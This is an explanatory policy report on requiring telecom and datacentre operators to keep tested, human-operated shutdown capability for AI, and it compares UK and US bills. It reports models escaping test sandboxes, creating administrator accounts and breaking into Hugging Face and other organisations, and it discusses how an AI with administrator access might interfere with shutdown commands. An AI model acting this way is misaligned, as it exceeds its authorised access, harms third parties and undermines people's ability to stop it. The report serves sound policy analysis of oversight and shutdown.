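# Mandatory human-operated shutdown capability for AI-dependent telecommunications and datacentre operators

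## What is to be shut down: AI in networks and datacentres

A shutdown capability is the equipment, access rights, procedures and trained staff that a company needs to stop a defined system within a defined time. Several proposals from 2026, including bills in the United Kingdom and the United States, would require telecommunications and datacentre companies to maintain this capability for artificial intelligence (AI) in case of an emergency. These companies can already switch some things off, since every datacentre has circuit breakers and every mobile operator can take a mast off the air. But "AI" in these companies covers two different things, and a duty to shut it down can require very different actions.

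Operational AI helps run a network or a datacentre, for example by routing traffic or controlling cooling. Hosted AI consists of the models that a datacentre's computers train or run for the owner or for customers, such as a chatbot company's model. Osborne Clarke's *How should data centre operators manage artificial intelligence compliance risk* (2025), a law firm's guide to the EU's AI Act, makes the same distinction. Software that monitors a building's water pressure or fire alarms can count as a high-risk safety component under the Act. For a customer's system, the duties fall on whoever provides or uses it and affect the datacentre mainly through contracts.

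An AI-dependent operator is a network or datacentre company whose normal service relies on operational AI, whose sites run hosted AI at scale, or both. *Operator-Controlled 6G* (2026), a paper on future mobile networks, lists both kinds of AI at the radio site. Operational AI puts cells to sleep, steers radio beams and balances load, while hosted AI inference only uses the computers installed there. One system can be both kinds. The datacentre cooling AI that DeepMind described in 2018 sent instructions from the cloud to the building it controlled, so it was hosted AI in one place and operational AI in another. Anyone about to switch off a datacentre therefore ought to know whether equipment elsewhere takes its settings from it.

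### What "shutdown" can mean

Withdrawing AI means disconnecting operational AI from the equipment it adjusts while calls still connect and servers still run. Fixed rules or staff then control the settings. The continued service, called fallback operation, may be slower or less efficient.

Stopping a workload ends one model or one customer's job while the rest of the building keeps running. Switching off a site or a network cuts its power or takes it out of service, along with everything that depends on it.

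An AI controller that adjusts antennas could receive faulty measurements and turn down the transmit power of several hundred masts in one evening. Staff would need to disconnect the controller, restore the last good settings and keep the network running, because people nearby must still be able to call an ambulance. Shutting down the whole network would cut off whatever service remained. During Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, the American operator T-Mobile used its autonomous network to make around 30,000 antenna changes to keep customers connected, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. A fault in such a system could spread just as widely.

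Now suppose that a criminal rents access to a capable model and uses it to break into other organisations' computers. Stopping the break-ins means suspending the criminal's account or, failing that, shutting down the model. Withdrawing the AI that manages the datacentre's power and cooling would not help, because those systems are working as designed. Such an emergency can also happen without a criminal. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) mentions an AI system that got into an Australian government portal after the portal had denied its first request.

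Switching off the site would also stop the model, but it could disrupt other services that depend on the site. In July 2022, two datacentres that served a National Health Service trust failed in a heatwave. Most clinical IT systems at three hospitals went down, and the trust incurred £1.4 million in unplanned technology costs, according to the UK government's *Data centres*, a policy paper last updated in March 2026. That outage was accidental, but a deliberate shutdown could affect the same kind of user. A graded stop is meant to limit such disruption through a sequence of measures that starts with the narrowest, such as suspending one account, and ends with cutting a site's power.

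### Inside a datacentre

A datacentre is a building full of computers and the machinery that powers and cools them. The computers, called servers, stand in racks, and those used for AI usually contain graphics processors or similar chips. Software called a job scheduler assigns each piece of work to particular servers. Storage holds customers' data, model weights (the numbers that training produced) and checkpoints (saved copies from which an interrupted training run can resume). An internal network connects the servers so that one large model can run across many of them. Electricity comes from the grid, with batteries and generators as backup, and the cooling plant removes heat using air or liquid.

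Hosted AI runs on servers assigned by the scheduler and uses the datacentre's storage and internal network. People can therefore stop it through the scheduler, by disconnecting servers, or by cutting power. None of these methods erases the weights, so a stopped model can be restarted. Stopping a model in one building also doesn't affect a copy in another.

Operational AI acts mostly on cooling and power. In a survey of suppliers for the Uptime Institute's *The Vendor Perspective* (2026), 37% offered AI features in their datacentre products and another 25% were developing them. Cooling and energy management were the most common uses, at 40% each. The Uptime Institute certifies datacentres and surveys the industry every year, and its research shows that operators are warier than their suppliers. In *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*, Smolaks (2025) reported that 73% of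 630 respondents would let well-trained AI analyse sensor data and alarms, 35% would let it control equipment, and 14% would let it change the configuration of electrical and mechanical plant. Smolaks knew of no product that made such configuration changes automatically. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found a similar order, with trust highest for lower-risk uses such as sensor analysis and predictive maintenance, and noted that expectations of AI's benefits had slipped a little.

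Withdrawing AI from most datacentres should therefore be fairly simple for now. Much of the software only advises, so staff can stop following it. Where it controls the chillers, there is a crude fallback, which is to run the cooling at full power. Vigilent, whose machine learning has controlled cooling since 2008, told Smolaks that it had never caused an outage, thanks to guardrails and fail-safes that switch to full cooling if the AI fails. That is the supplier's own account, but the design is plausible because full cooling protects the servers, though it wastes electricity. However, S&P Global (2026) reported that buyers now want platforms that can trigger automatic responses across both power and cooling, and that previously separate control systems are merging. A single program controlling both would be harder to remove than one that only optimises chillers.

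Who holds the controls also differs between companies. The UK policy paper defines a datacentre service as the building with its data hall, electricity supply, environmental control, security and resilience systems. The planned rules would cover sites with at least one megawatt of rated computing load, or ten megawatts if the site serves only its owner. The definition leaves out the job scheduler. A colocation company, which rents space and power to tenants who bring their own servers, can therefore meet the definition without having a login to any machine in the hall. It can switch off the hall, but only the tenant, or the tenant's cloud customer, can stop one model and leave the others running.

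Hosted AI often shares buildings with other computing. Some sites exist only for generative AI, but Donnellan and colleagues found that they are still few compared with conventional datacentres. When asked what drives their densest racks, 21% of respondents named training generative models and 21% named running them, while ordinary business software such as databases was by far the most common answer. In a mixed building, the main breaker is a poor tool for stopping a model because it also cuts power to everything else running there.

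### Inside a telecommunications network

In a mobile network, phones connect to the radio access network, which consists of masts, antennas and base stations. The transport network carries traffic between sites over fibre and routers. The core verifies each subscriber's identity, sets up calls and data sessions, and connects them to other networks. Staff use management systems to monitor equipment across the network, change its settings and send out repair crews. A fixed-line network differs mainly at the edge, where cables to homes and offices replace the masts.

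*From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the pattern that these parts share. Each produces observations, such as alarms, counters and logs, and has settings that an authorised person or program can change. AI reads the observations and recommends or makes changes. In the radio network it adjusts antennas and beams, and puts idle cells to sleep to save energy. In transport networks it steers traffic and predicts faults. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) includes cases of simulation to prevent failures in an internet-protocol network and of fault prediction on optical links. *Operator-Controlled 6G* lists software that takes a stated goal and deploys and updates radio and core functions to meet it. In the management systems, language models now help to diagnose faults and draft configuration changes.

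An operator that wants to withdraw AI is unlikely to find it all in one place. TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers, divides operations into a resource layer next to the equipment, a service layer above it and a business layer that deals with customers. According to *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026), every layer in this architecture has its own local intelligence, and the resource layer contains self-contained domains that each sense, reason, decide and act in a loop. Cutting off one domain's loop leaves the others running, which is useful if the fault is confined to that domain but a problem if nobody is sure where the fault is. Some of the AI need not be shut down, such as a model that tailors marketing offers, because it is very unlikely to put a mast out of service.

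How much authority an AI system has matters as much as where it is located. Zhang and colleagues distinguish systems that only advise, systems whose changes wait for a person's approval, and systems that act automatically within an authorised scope. In the language-model systems they reviewed, changes are carried out outside the model, through separate controllers, checks and approvals. Staff can withdraw an advisory tool by no longer reading its output, but to withdraw a system that acts automatically, someone has to revoke its power to change settings and then find out what it has already changed.

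### How far networks run themselves

The telecommunications industry measures this handover on TM Forum's scale from 0 to 5. The scale divides work into five tasks: awareness (what is happening), analysis (why), decision (what to do), execution (doing it) and intent (setting the goal). The blueprint assigns each task to people, the system or both.

| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
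|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1: assisted | Both | Both | People | People | People |
| 2: partial autonomy | System | Both | Both | People | People |
| 3: conditional autonomy | System | System | Both | Both | People |
| 4: high autonomy | System | System | System | System | Both |
| 5: full autonomy | System | System | System | System | System |

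According to TM Forum, Level 4 requires AI because at that level the system generates the rules the network uses to optimise itself. But a Level 4 award seldom covers a whole network. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) points out that assessors score one job in one part of the network. Australia's NBN Co, for instance, earned the country's first Level 4 validation in June 2026 for handling one problem, a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades fixed wireless service. An AI agent predicts the degradation, isolates the cause, then generates and carries out a fix, with automatic rollback and no human intervention "in the standard operational flow". That description does not cover operation outside the standard flow, where emergencies tend to happen.

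The number of validations has grown quickly. TM Forum launched the programme in June 2025, and TelecomTV's *Thai telco True boasts level 4 automation* reported 48 certificates by that November. A TM Forum update in June 2026 reported 40 validations for 17 operators, which must be a narrower count than the running total. TeleSemana's *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (2026) reported that TM Forum awarded more than 35 validations at its Asian event in November 2026.

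Operators are automating their networks as a whole much more slowly than individual jobs. In 2025 an IBM executive quoted in TM Forum's *DTW Ignite new AN level assessment service validates progress toward Level 4* said that 6% of operators claimed Level 4 networks. In TM Forum's March 2026 report, as summarised by Fierce Network, 21% of respondents placed their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier, and TM Forum put most operators between Levels 2 and 3. The survey covered only 125 people at 80 companies, and TM Forum itself found its assessment tool too subjective. A study by the consultancy Accenture put 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1. Operators also seem to rate themselves lower in private. In Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026), an executive at Blue Planet, which sells automation software, said that operators publicly claim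 to be between Levels 3 and 4, while one very large North American carrier admits to being between 1 and 2. This is only an anecdote, and Blue Planet benefits if customers feel behind. Still, it seems safe to say that most networks keep people involved in decisions for most jobs, while a growing number of narrow jobs run without them.

A legislator would do better to base the duty on what a given system has permission to change, and whether normal service relies on it, than on an automation level such as Level 4 and above. As the table shows, the system carries out every change from Level 2 upwards, so a network with a modest score can still push a bad setting to thousands of sites. The scale measures who does the work or, in the terms of *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a study of AI agents in networks, how much of the decision loop the system owns, but not whether people could take the work back. Zhang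 and colleagues make the related point that the degree of automation is an unreliable guide to whether a system deserves trust to change the network.

### What "human-operated" and "tested" add

A shutdown is human-operated if people can start and complete it without help from the AI they are stopping or from systems that AI controls. They may still press a button that runs an ordinary script. A shutdown does not qualify if it has a hidden dependence on AI, as when an engineer logs in from home over the network that the faulty controller manages, or when the AI-run building system also works the lock on the switchroom door. The usual remedy is out-of-band access, a separate route for controlling equipment that still works when the main network is down.

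Operators need a working way to take control from the AI, as well as the formal authority to do so. 3GPP's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, part of the technical standards for mobile networks, gives a decision that a human has reviewed priority over the system's own at every level, but this has no effect if the order never reaches the equipment. With DeepMind's cooling system, operators could leave AI control at any time, and on-site rules then took over. The on-site control system also checked each of the AI's instructions against its own limits, so it was already part of normal operation before anyone needed it as a fallback.

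A shutdown also requires staff who are present and know what to do. For now, operators still have people in place. The research firm TeckNexus, cited by Telecoms Tech News, tracks 50 operators and found none that had removed the human reviewer from handling exceptions. But at a London conference in 2026, the acting technology chief of the operator Telenor described an ideal network that would run like an automated car plant, with 20 employees. Twenty people might be able to supervise a national network when nothing goes wrong, but running it by hand after withdrawing the AI is a different job, which they would seldom have practised. Datacentres face a milder version of this problem. The Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) treats the effect of AI tools on staff performance as a valid concern, especially as newer models manage processes deeper in operational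 decisions.

"Tested" means that there is evidence the shutdown works, not just a design for it. The passwords may have expired, the fallback rules may date from a smaller network, and the one engineer who knew the sequence may have left. These faults stay hidden in normal running because nobody uses the shutdown then. Engineers in other industries look for them with a proof test, which exercises a rarely used safety function. Telecommunications operators still have progress to make in showing that their AI controls work. Newman, in *Why trust and assurance are key to AI success*, reported a TM Forum survey of 130 operators in which 72% were confident that their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence that an outsider could review. The survey covered AI governance in general, not shutdown, but there is little reason to expect better records for a function that most operators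 hope never to use.

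## Whether to require it: the arguments for and against

Few telecommunications or datacentre companies have shown outsiders that they could stop their AI in an emergency. Campaigners and some legislators want the law to require them to have this ability. In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel worked with the campaign group ControlAI on an amendment that would give a minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of datacentres or AI systems. In ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, Sobel calls the gap between the threats and the country's preparedness "untenable". In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced a bill aimed at the developers of the most powerful models. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who supports the bill, complained in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no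 existing law guarantees that those developers can shut a system down when it malfunctions or escapes control.

### No time to build a stop

The main argument for a duty is that a company cannot install switches, agree access rights with its tenants and train a night shift while an attack is under way. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) make a similar case to governments in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They list the tools a state would need to halt dangerous AI, from tracking chips to inspecting datacentres, and conclude that states must develop them before the need arises. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears that advanced AI could lead to human extinction.

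They see no technological hurdle to restricting AI at the datacentre level, whereas the equivalent controls inside chips lack even working prototypes. Datacentre operators therefore need time mostly for organisational work: establishing which customer runs what, who may order a stop, and who is on site to carry it out.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, examines cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. It finds the same kind of gap, with no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It warns that containment may fail if the AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, and recommends that developers write escalation rules and rehearse them regularly.

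An opponent can reply that companies already stop their AI without a statute. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a pre-release model after the model left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). That pause was narrow and seems to have worked, but a larger incident that OpenAI disclosed the next day is a harder test of this argument.

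### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack computers. It had switched off some safeguards and was running the test in an environment designed to keep the models off the internet. An internal research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to the public, played a smaller part. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the evidence suggested the models were trying to get solutions to the test.

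OpenAI later published a technical report with the dates. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research environment. Staff traced it to the test, and the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal software service. Staff took the service offline, and testing resumed on 7 July. The agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

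Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own systems. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. A separate alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests, and a day later OpenAI connected its own agents with the intrusion. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using that family of research models was shut down. On 29 July, they found one more checkpoint from the family, with a little traffic, and shut that down too.

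Other laboratories then looked through their own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In August, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts and found a fourth case, from January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another organisation during testing, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also had an incident, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

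Cutting the power to OpenAI's site before 11 July would probably have prevented the break-in. But the staff who saw the warning on 27 June did not think it justified stopping even one test, so they were very unlikely to shut down a building. Between 13 and 20 July OpenAI did not know that its agents had done anything to Hugging Face, so it had no reason to use a shutdown switch, and a minister with the power to close any datacentre in the country would not have known which one to close. Once OpenAI did know, it could stop the tests and the models without closing the site.

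The one serious point on the other side is that an AI with administrator access might be able to interfere with the software commands meant to stop it. By 19 July the agents had that access to an OpenAI research cluster, and responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. The agents did not interfere with shutdown commands, as far as OpenAI's account shows, but if an AI did, staff would need a stop that doesn't pass through any system it can reach, and a circuit breaker is the obvious one. Staff also found the last checkpoint ten days after the alert of 19 July, which suggests that even a well-resourced developer can lose track of what it is running.

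Supporters of the American bill cite the breach, though it is an imperfect example. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill's reporting duty covers only events outside structured testing, and that the breach began in a test.

### What operators would do without a duty

A second argument for a duty is that, without one, companies would normally spend less on prevention than society would want. A company that pays for a shutdown capability bears the whole cost, but much of the harm from an AI emergency falls on others, such as the owners of the computers that a hosted model attacks. Economists call this an externality. OpenAI's first statement, issued after another company had suffered the intrusion, shows the trade-off for a developer. OpenAI said that it was tightening its infrastructure controls "at the cost of research velocity".

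The argument rests more on reasoning about incentives than on measured spending, and it is much stronger for hosted AI than for operational AI. A mobile operator whose AI controller turns down its masts loses calls, customers and possibly its licence, so it already has good reason to be able to disconnect the controller. It doesn't bear all the harm, though, since a caller who cannot reach an ambulance loses more than the operator does. A colocation company has much less to gain from being able to stop a tenant's model, because it earns rent while the model runs and may breach its contract by interfering. If legislators accept the incentive argument, they should expect a duty to change behaviour most among companies that host AI.

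Shutdown exercises are easy to cut, like other spending on rare events, because a manager who cancels one saves money and may see no bad result for many years. The UK amendment would require regular emergency exercises (Computer Weekly, *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*). An exercise ought to reveal something like the last checkpoint in the OpenAI case, because staff who practise stopping every copy of a model will soon find out whether their list of copies is complete. The usual objection is that exercises can themselves interrupt service. That is a reason to start with small ones, but it does little to justify relying on an untested shutdown.

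The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of the last argument for a duty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are poor at watching for rare events, and their manual skills fade without use. They are also likely to take over in abnormal conditions, when they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

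This argument applies strongly to operational AI. A network engineer who has approved an AI's routing changes for five years will be slower at working out the routes alone, and an operator has little commercial reason to pay for practice while the AI performs well. Fallback operation under fixed rules needs less skill than full manual control when it means running cooling at full power, but this is less true for a national mobile network, where someone has to decide which of the AI's past changes to undo. The argument is weaker for hosted AI because nobody ever ran a language model by hand, so the skill that staff could lose is carrying out the shutdown procedure.

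### Work and models that move elsewhere

The most common objection is that a shutdown order covers buildings in one country, while software can run anywhere. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds* makes this point about banks and trading firms, which design their systems to survive the loss of a site. If a UK datacentre is shut down, traffic may move to another region, backups may start and queued tasks may continue. An AI agent may also have sent instructions that other services will carry out after the model has stopped. A developer who dislikes the duty could train its models abroad from the start.

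Barnett and colleagues concede much of this. They think shutting down AI is technically fairly straightforward while it stays in datacentres, but they are unsure that anyone could shut it down if it has spread across personal computers.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines that later stage. It assumes that an AI threatens catastrophe and has spread around the world, or soon will, and it considers three measures the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice. The first is to detonate nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere or in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Ordinary building materials would shield many computers, the power grid might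 fail, and other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for an attack.

The second option is to shut down the internet, which has no central off switch. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run the root servers of its address system. If they shut those servers down, stored copies of the addresses would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need the address system. Physically disconnecting the network would mean sending people to hundreds of sites around the world, and private links and satellites would still carry some traffic. The third option is to release other AI programs that delete the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer regards this as speculative and notes that people could lose control of those programs too.

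Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. He leaves out local measures such as cutting power to datacentres, but says they would probably be better where the authorities can identify specific targets. The objection is right that a national shutdown duty will not stop an AI that has already spread, but because the alternatives at that point are so bad, a quick local stop beforehand becomes more valuable.

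This objection applies less to operational AI. A mobile network's masts and routers stay where they are, and if an AI controller runs in a foreign cloud, the operator can cut the controller's connection to its equipment without having to find every copy of the model.

Vermeer also concludes that preventing a rogue AI matters most, which leads to another objection, that money and attention spent on shutdown might come at the expense of prevention. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from the SANS Internet Storm Center, draws old-fashioned lessons from the Hugging Face breach: isolate whatever runs code and monitor credentials closely. Those measures act before harm occurs. A shutdown can only limit harm, and only once someone notices the problem, which took seven months in Anthropic's January case.

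Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sees the opposite imbalance, with research on loss of control devoted almost entirely to alignment and prevention and very little to response. Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which people could regain control at extreme cost from those in which they could not regain it at all, and the second kind calls for investment in resilience beforehand. Prevention and shutdown also require much of the same work. A-Team Insight's list of what firms need for a targeted stop includes an inventory of AI systems, a map of what depends on them, and the ability to revoke credentials. A company with all three would also be better at preventing a breach. A duty to install only a large circuit breaker would do much less for prevention.

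### Who controls the switch

Foreign ownership may also limit the reach of emergency powers. Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud provider Civo, supports such powers but told ITPro that they solve only half the problem, because American companies supply so much of the UK's computing and could cut it off themselves. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* also cites a survey by Proton, a Swiss email and storage company, in which 74% of businesses in the UK and Europe worried about losing access to services. The concern is reasonable, although both companies sell alternatives to American suppliers and so gain if customers worry.

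Andrea Miotti of ControlAI uses sovereignty as an argument for the power, saying that the UK is not truly sovereign on AI if it "can't pull the plug" during a national security threat. Staff at a datacentre in Britain can physically open a breaker whoever owns the company. But foreign ownership makes it more likely that shutting down the whole site will be the only option, because the login that suspends one account or model may belong to a team in California that is slow or unwilling to act. A legislator could reduce the problem by requiring foreign-owned operators to keep staff in the UK with the authority and access to make these narrower stops.

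A foreign government's decision can cut off an operator's AI, and the cutoff can be broader than the government ordered. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that barred access by foreign nationals. Roll Call reported that Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls later that month. A European network operator that had built its fault diagnosis on one of those models would have needed fallback operation at once, even though nothing had malfunctioned. This is a practical argument for part of the duty, because an operator may have to manage without its AI even if nobody ever orders a shutdown.

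The Anthropic suspension also harmed people whom the order was not meant to affect. A site shutdown can do far more harm of this kind, as it did in 2022 when an NHS trust lost most of its clinical systems. A-Team Insight points out that trading, settlement and risk systems may depend on the same infrastructure as the AI that an official wants to stop. It judges a targeted stop more proportionate but harder to carry out, and says that an operator that has not prepared one must choose between leaving a dangerous system running and disabling unrelated services. That choice is a good reason to oppose a duty limited to cutting power and to require the narrower steps.

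A shutdown mechanism could attract attackers. Someone who stole the right credentials could shut down a datacentre or mobile network without finding a weakness in its ordinary systems. Vermeer describes a comparable problem in internet security, where cryptographic checks added to protect traffic routing depend on a few central keys, giving attackers new targets. A shutdown that a ministry could trigger remotely at every site would concentrate risk in much the same way.

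The danger depends heavily on design. A breaker in a locked room, which two employees operate after checking an order by telephone, adds little for a remote attacker to exploit. It is slower than a remote command and needs people nearby, but these drawbacks seem acceptable for the widest measures. For narrow measures, such as suspending an account, remote access is useful and wrongful use does less damage.

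### Abuse by governments

Governments could also use a shutdown capability against their own citizens, as some already do by cutting internet access. *When repression meets resistance*, the latest annual count by the digital rights group Access Now and its partners, records 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. The count includes blocks on particular platforms as well as complete blackouts. Conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 shutdowns, and 70 shutdowns coincided with grave human rights abuses such as murder and torture. Myanmar had the most shutdowns, with 95, followed by India with 65.

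The practice extends beyond dictatorships. According to The Wire, the seven countries new to the list in 2025 included Lithuania and the United States. The safety reasons governments give do not always hold up. Russian authorities justified many mobile internet cuts as protection against drones, but Access Now found that many took place in areas without drone attacks. Governments could use an "AI emergency" as the same kind of excuse. As summarised in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026), the American bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. An official could stretch that definition to cover many ordinary software faults.

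One reply is that these governments imposed 313 shutdowns without any AI law, by giving orders to operators who could already turn off their networks. The main dangers in telecommunications are therefore the legal power to order a shutdown and weak limits on that power, rather than the equipment. The UK proposal would give datacentre operators as much notice as possible and let them challenge an order in the High Court, though an urgent shutdown may take effect before the court rules.

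A censor wants to switch off the network itself and would gain almost nothing from withdrawing its operational AI, because people could still call and message each other. A telecommunications duty can therefore require operators to be able to withdraw that AI without creating any new power to order a network shutdown, and given Access Now's figures, legislators would be wise to write it that way. This separation is harder for datacentres, because a government that can close a site over a dangerous model can also close one that hosts a newspaper.

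### How many orders would be mistaken

Even an honest government can shut down a site by mistake. This is one kind of false stop, a shutdown that no emergency justified. Malfunctions and attacks can also cause one. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a series of crisis exercises, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and a key need was to work out who was behind the attack. Officials under that pressure could easily shut down the wrong site.

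Mistakes will make up a large share of shutdown orders if real emergencies are rare. Take a country with about 190 datacentres, which gives roughly 10,000 site-weeks a year, and assume the following rates:

- The chance *p* of a real emergency at a given site in a given week is 1 in 10,000, or about one a year nationally.
- The chance *d* that monitoring detects a real emergency is 90%.
- The chance *f* of a false alarm at a given site in a quiet week is 1 in 1,000.

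If officials order a site shutdown after every alarm, the share of orders that are mistaken is

*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*].

In an average year that means about 10 mistaken orders and 0.9 justified ones, so 92% of shutdowns would be false stops. An alarm that stays silent in 999 quiet weeks out of 1,000 sounds excellent, but there are so many quiet weeks that its few errors outnumber the emergencies. Better monitoring helps a great deal, as the table shows:

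| False alarms per quiet site-week | Mistaken orders a year | Justified orders a year | Share mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.9 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.9 | 92% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.9 | 53% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |

The share of orders that are mistaken would also fall if emergencies were more frequent. With ten a year instead of one, and the original false-alarm rate, it would be 53%.

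These rates are assumptions, but incidents were also rare in a real review by Anthropic. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 test runs and found its first three incidents in six of them, or about 0.004%. An alarm that caught all six and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others would have raised 141 false alarms, 96% of its total. The figure comes from test runs of models without their usual safeguards, not from datacentres, so it doesn't measure how often a whole site would need to close, but it does suggest that the assumed rarity is plausible.

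A graded stop makes most errors much less harmful, though it does not make the alarm more accurate. Suppose each site has 1,000 customers and any stop lasts 12 hours. Ten mistaken site shutdowns a year would deprive innocent customers of 120,000 customer-hours of service. Now suppose staff respond to each alarm by suspending only the suspect account while they investigate, and close the site only if they confirm an emergency. Assume the investigation clears 95% of false alarms and confirms 95% of real ones.

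The ten mistaken suspensions then account for 120 lost customer-hours a year. One false alarm in 20 still leads to a site shutdown. That is one shutdown every two years, which adds an average of 6,000 customer-hours a year. The total is 6,120, about a twentieth of the original figure. Mistaken shutdowns make up 37% of the remaining site shutdowns, down from 92%.

With this method, staff would wrongly dismiss a real emergency about once in 22 years. If suspending the account does not contain the problem, the harm continues while they investigate. The method also works only if there is a suspect account to suspend. If an AI has taken over the systems that manage the accounts, staff may have to use the breaker immediately, on weaker evidence than they would like.

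For operational AI, the first step can be even less drastic. If the fallback works, switching to it by mistake might waste some electricity or slow some traffic for an evening, so an operator can reasonably withdraw the AI on a fairly weak suspicion. The same reasoning applies to the warning that OpenAI's staff received on 27 June. Closing a datacentre over it would have been hard to defend, but pausing one test for a day would have lost only a day of testing.

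## Bills that would create the duty

An operator can avoid most of the harm from mistaken orders by suspending an account before closing a site, but only if it has prepared to suspend accounts beforehand. The wording of the duty determines whether the law requires this preparation, and the two main proposals of 2026 differ on almost every point.

Alex Sobel's proposal is new clause 12, an amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the cyber-security rules for essential services. UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026) lists seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one Plaid Cymru MP and one independent as co-sponsors. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding, tabled a revised version, included in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). The American bill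 is H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

Three other texts come closer to imposing a duty on infrastructure operators. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which included a clause on large computing clusters, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 began as a bill with a shutdown duty, but the duty was removed before enactment. In January 2026, PauseAI UK (2026), a group that campaigns to pause development of the most advanced AI, sent MPs a draft duty for operators of essential services.

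### Who has to comply

New clause 12 would apply to operators of datacentres "used for the training, deployment or operation of AI systems", according to the text in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It uses the wider Bill's definition of a datacentre, including the megawatt thresholds. It defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That probably includes spam filters, so the clause would cover nearly every commercial datacentre unless ministers narrowed it in regulations. Sobel told the Commons that the equipment would require a small investment at "a handful of data centres" (Hansard, 2026). The number would be that small only if the regulations were much narrower than the clause requires.

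The clause also puts the whole duty on the datacentre operator, which is a problem for a colocation company that cannot log in to its tenants' servers. The Lords version addresses this by adding "AI providers", meaning anyone who makes AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. A chatbot company renting space in a datacentre would then have to prepare the narrow stop that the colocation company cannot carry out.

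H.R. 9917 would apply only to a company that operates a covered model or a system that includes one, offers the technology to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. A model is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cyber-security agency, would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that, so the thresholds could soon change.

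The bill therefore binds companies that offer AI, not datacentre or telecommunications operators as such. A colocation company neither operates its tenants' models nor offers them to anyone. A large cloud company would be covered if it sold enough access to covered models, but not merely for owning datacentres. A mobile operator that uses a covered model to diagnose faults operates a system that incorporates one but doesn't offer that system to others, so it would be covered only if it also sold AI services on a very large scale.

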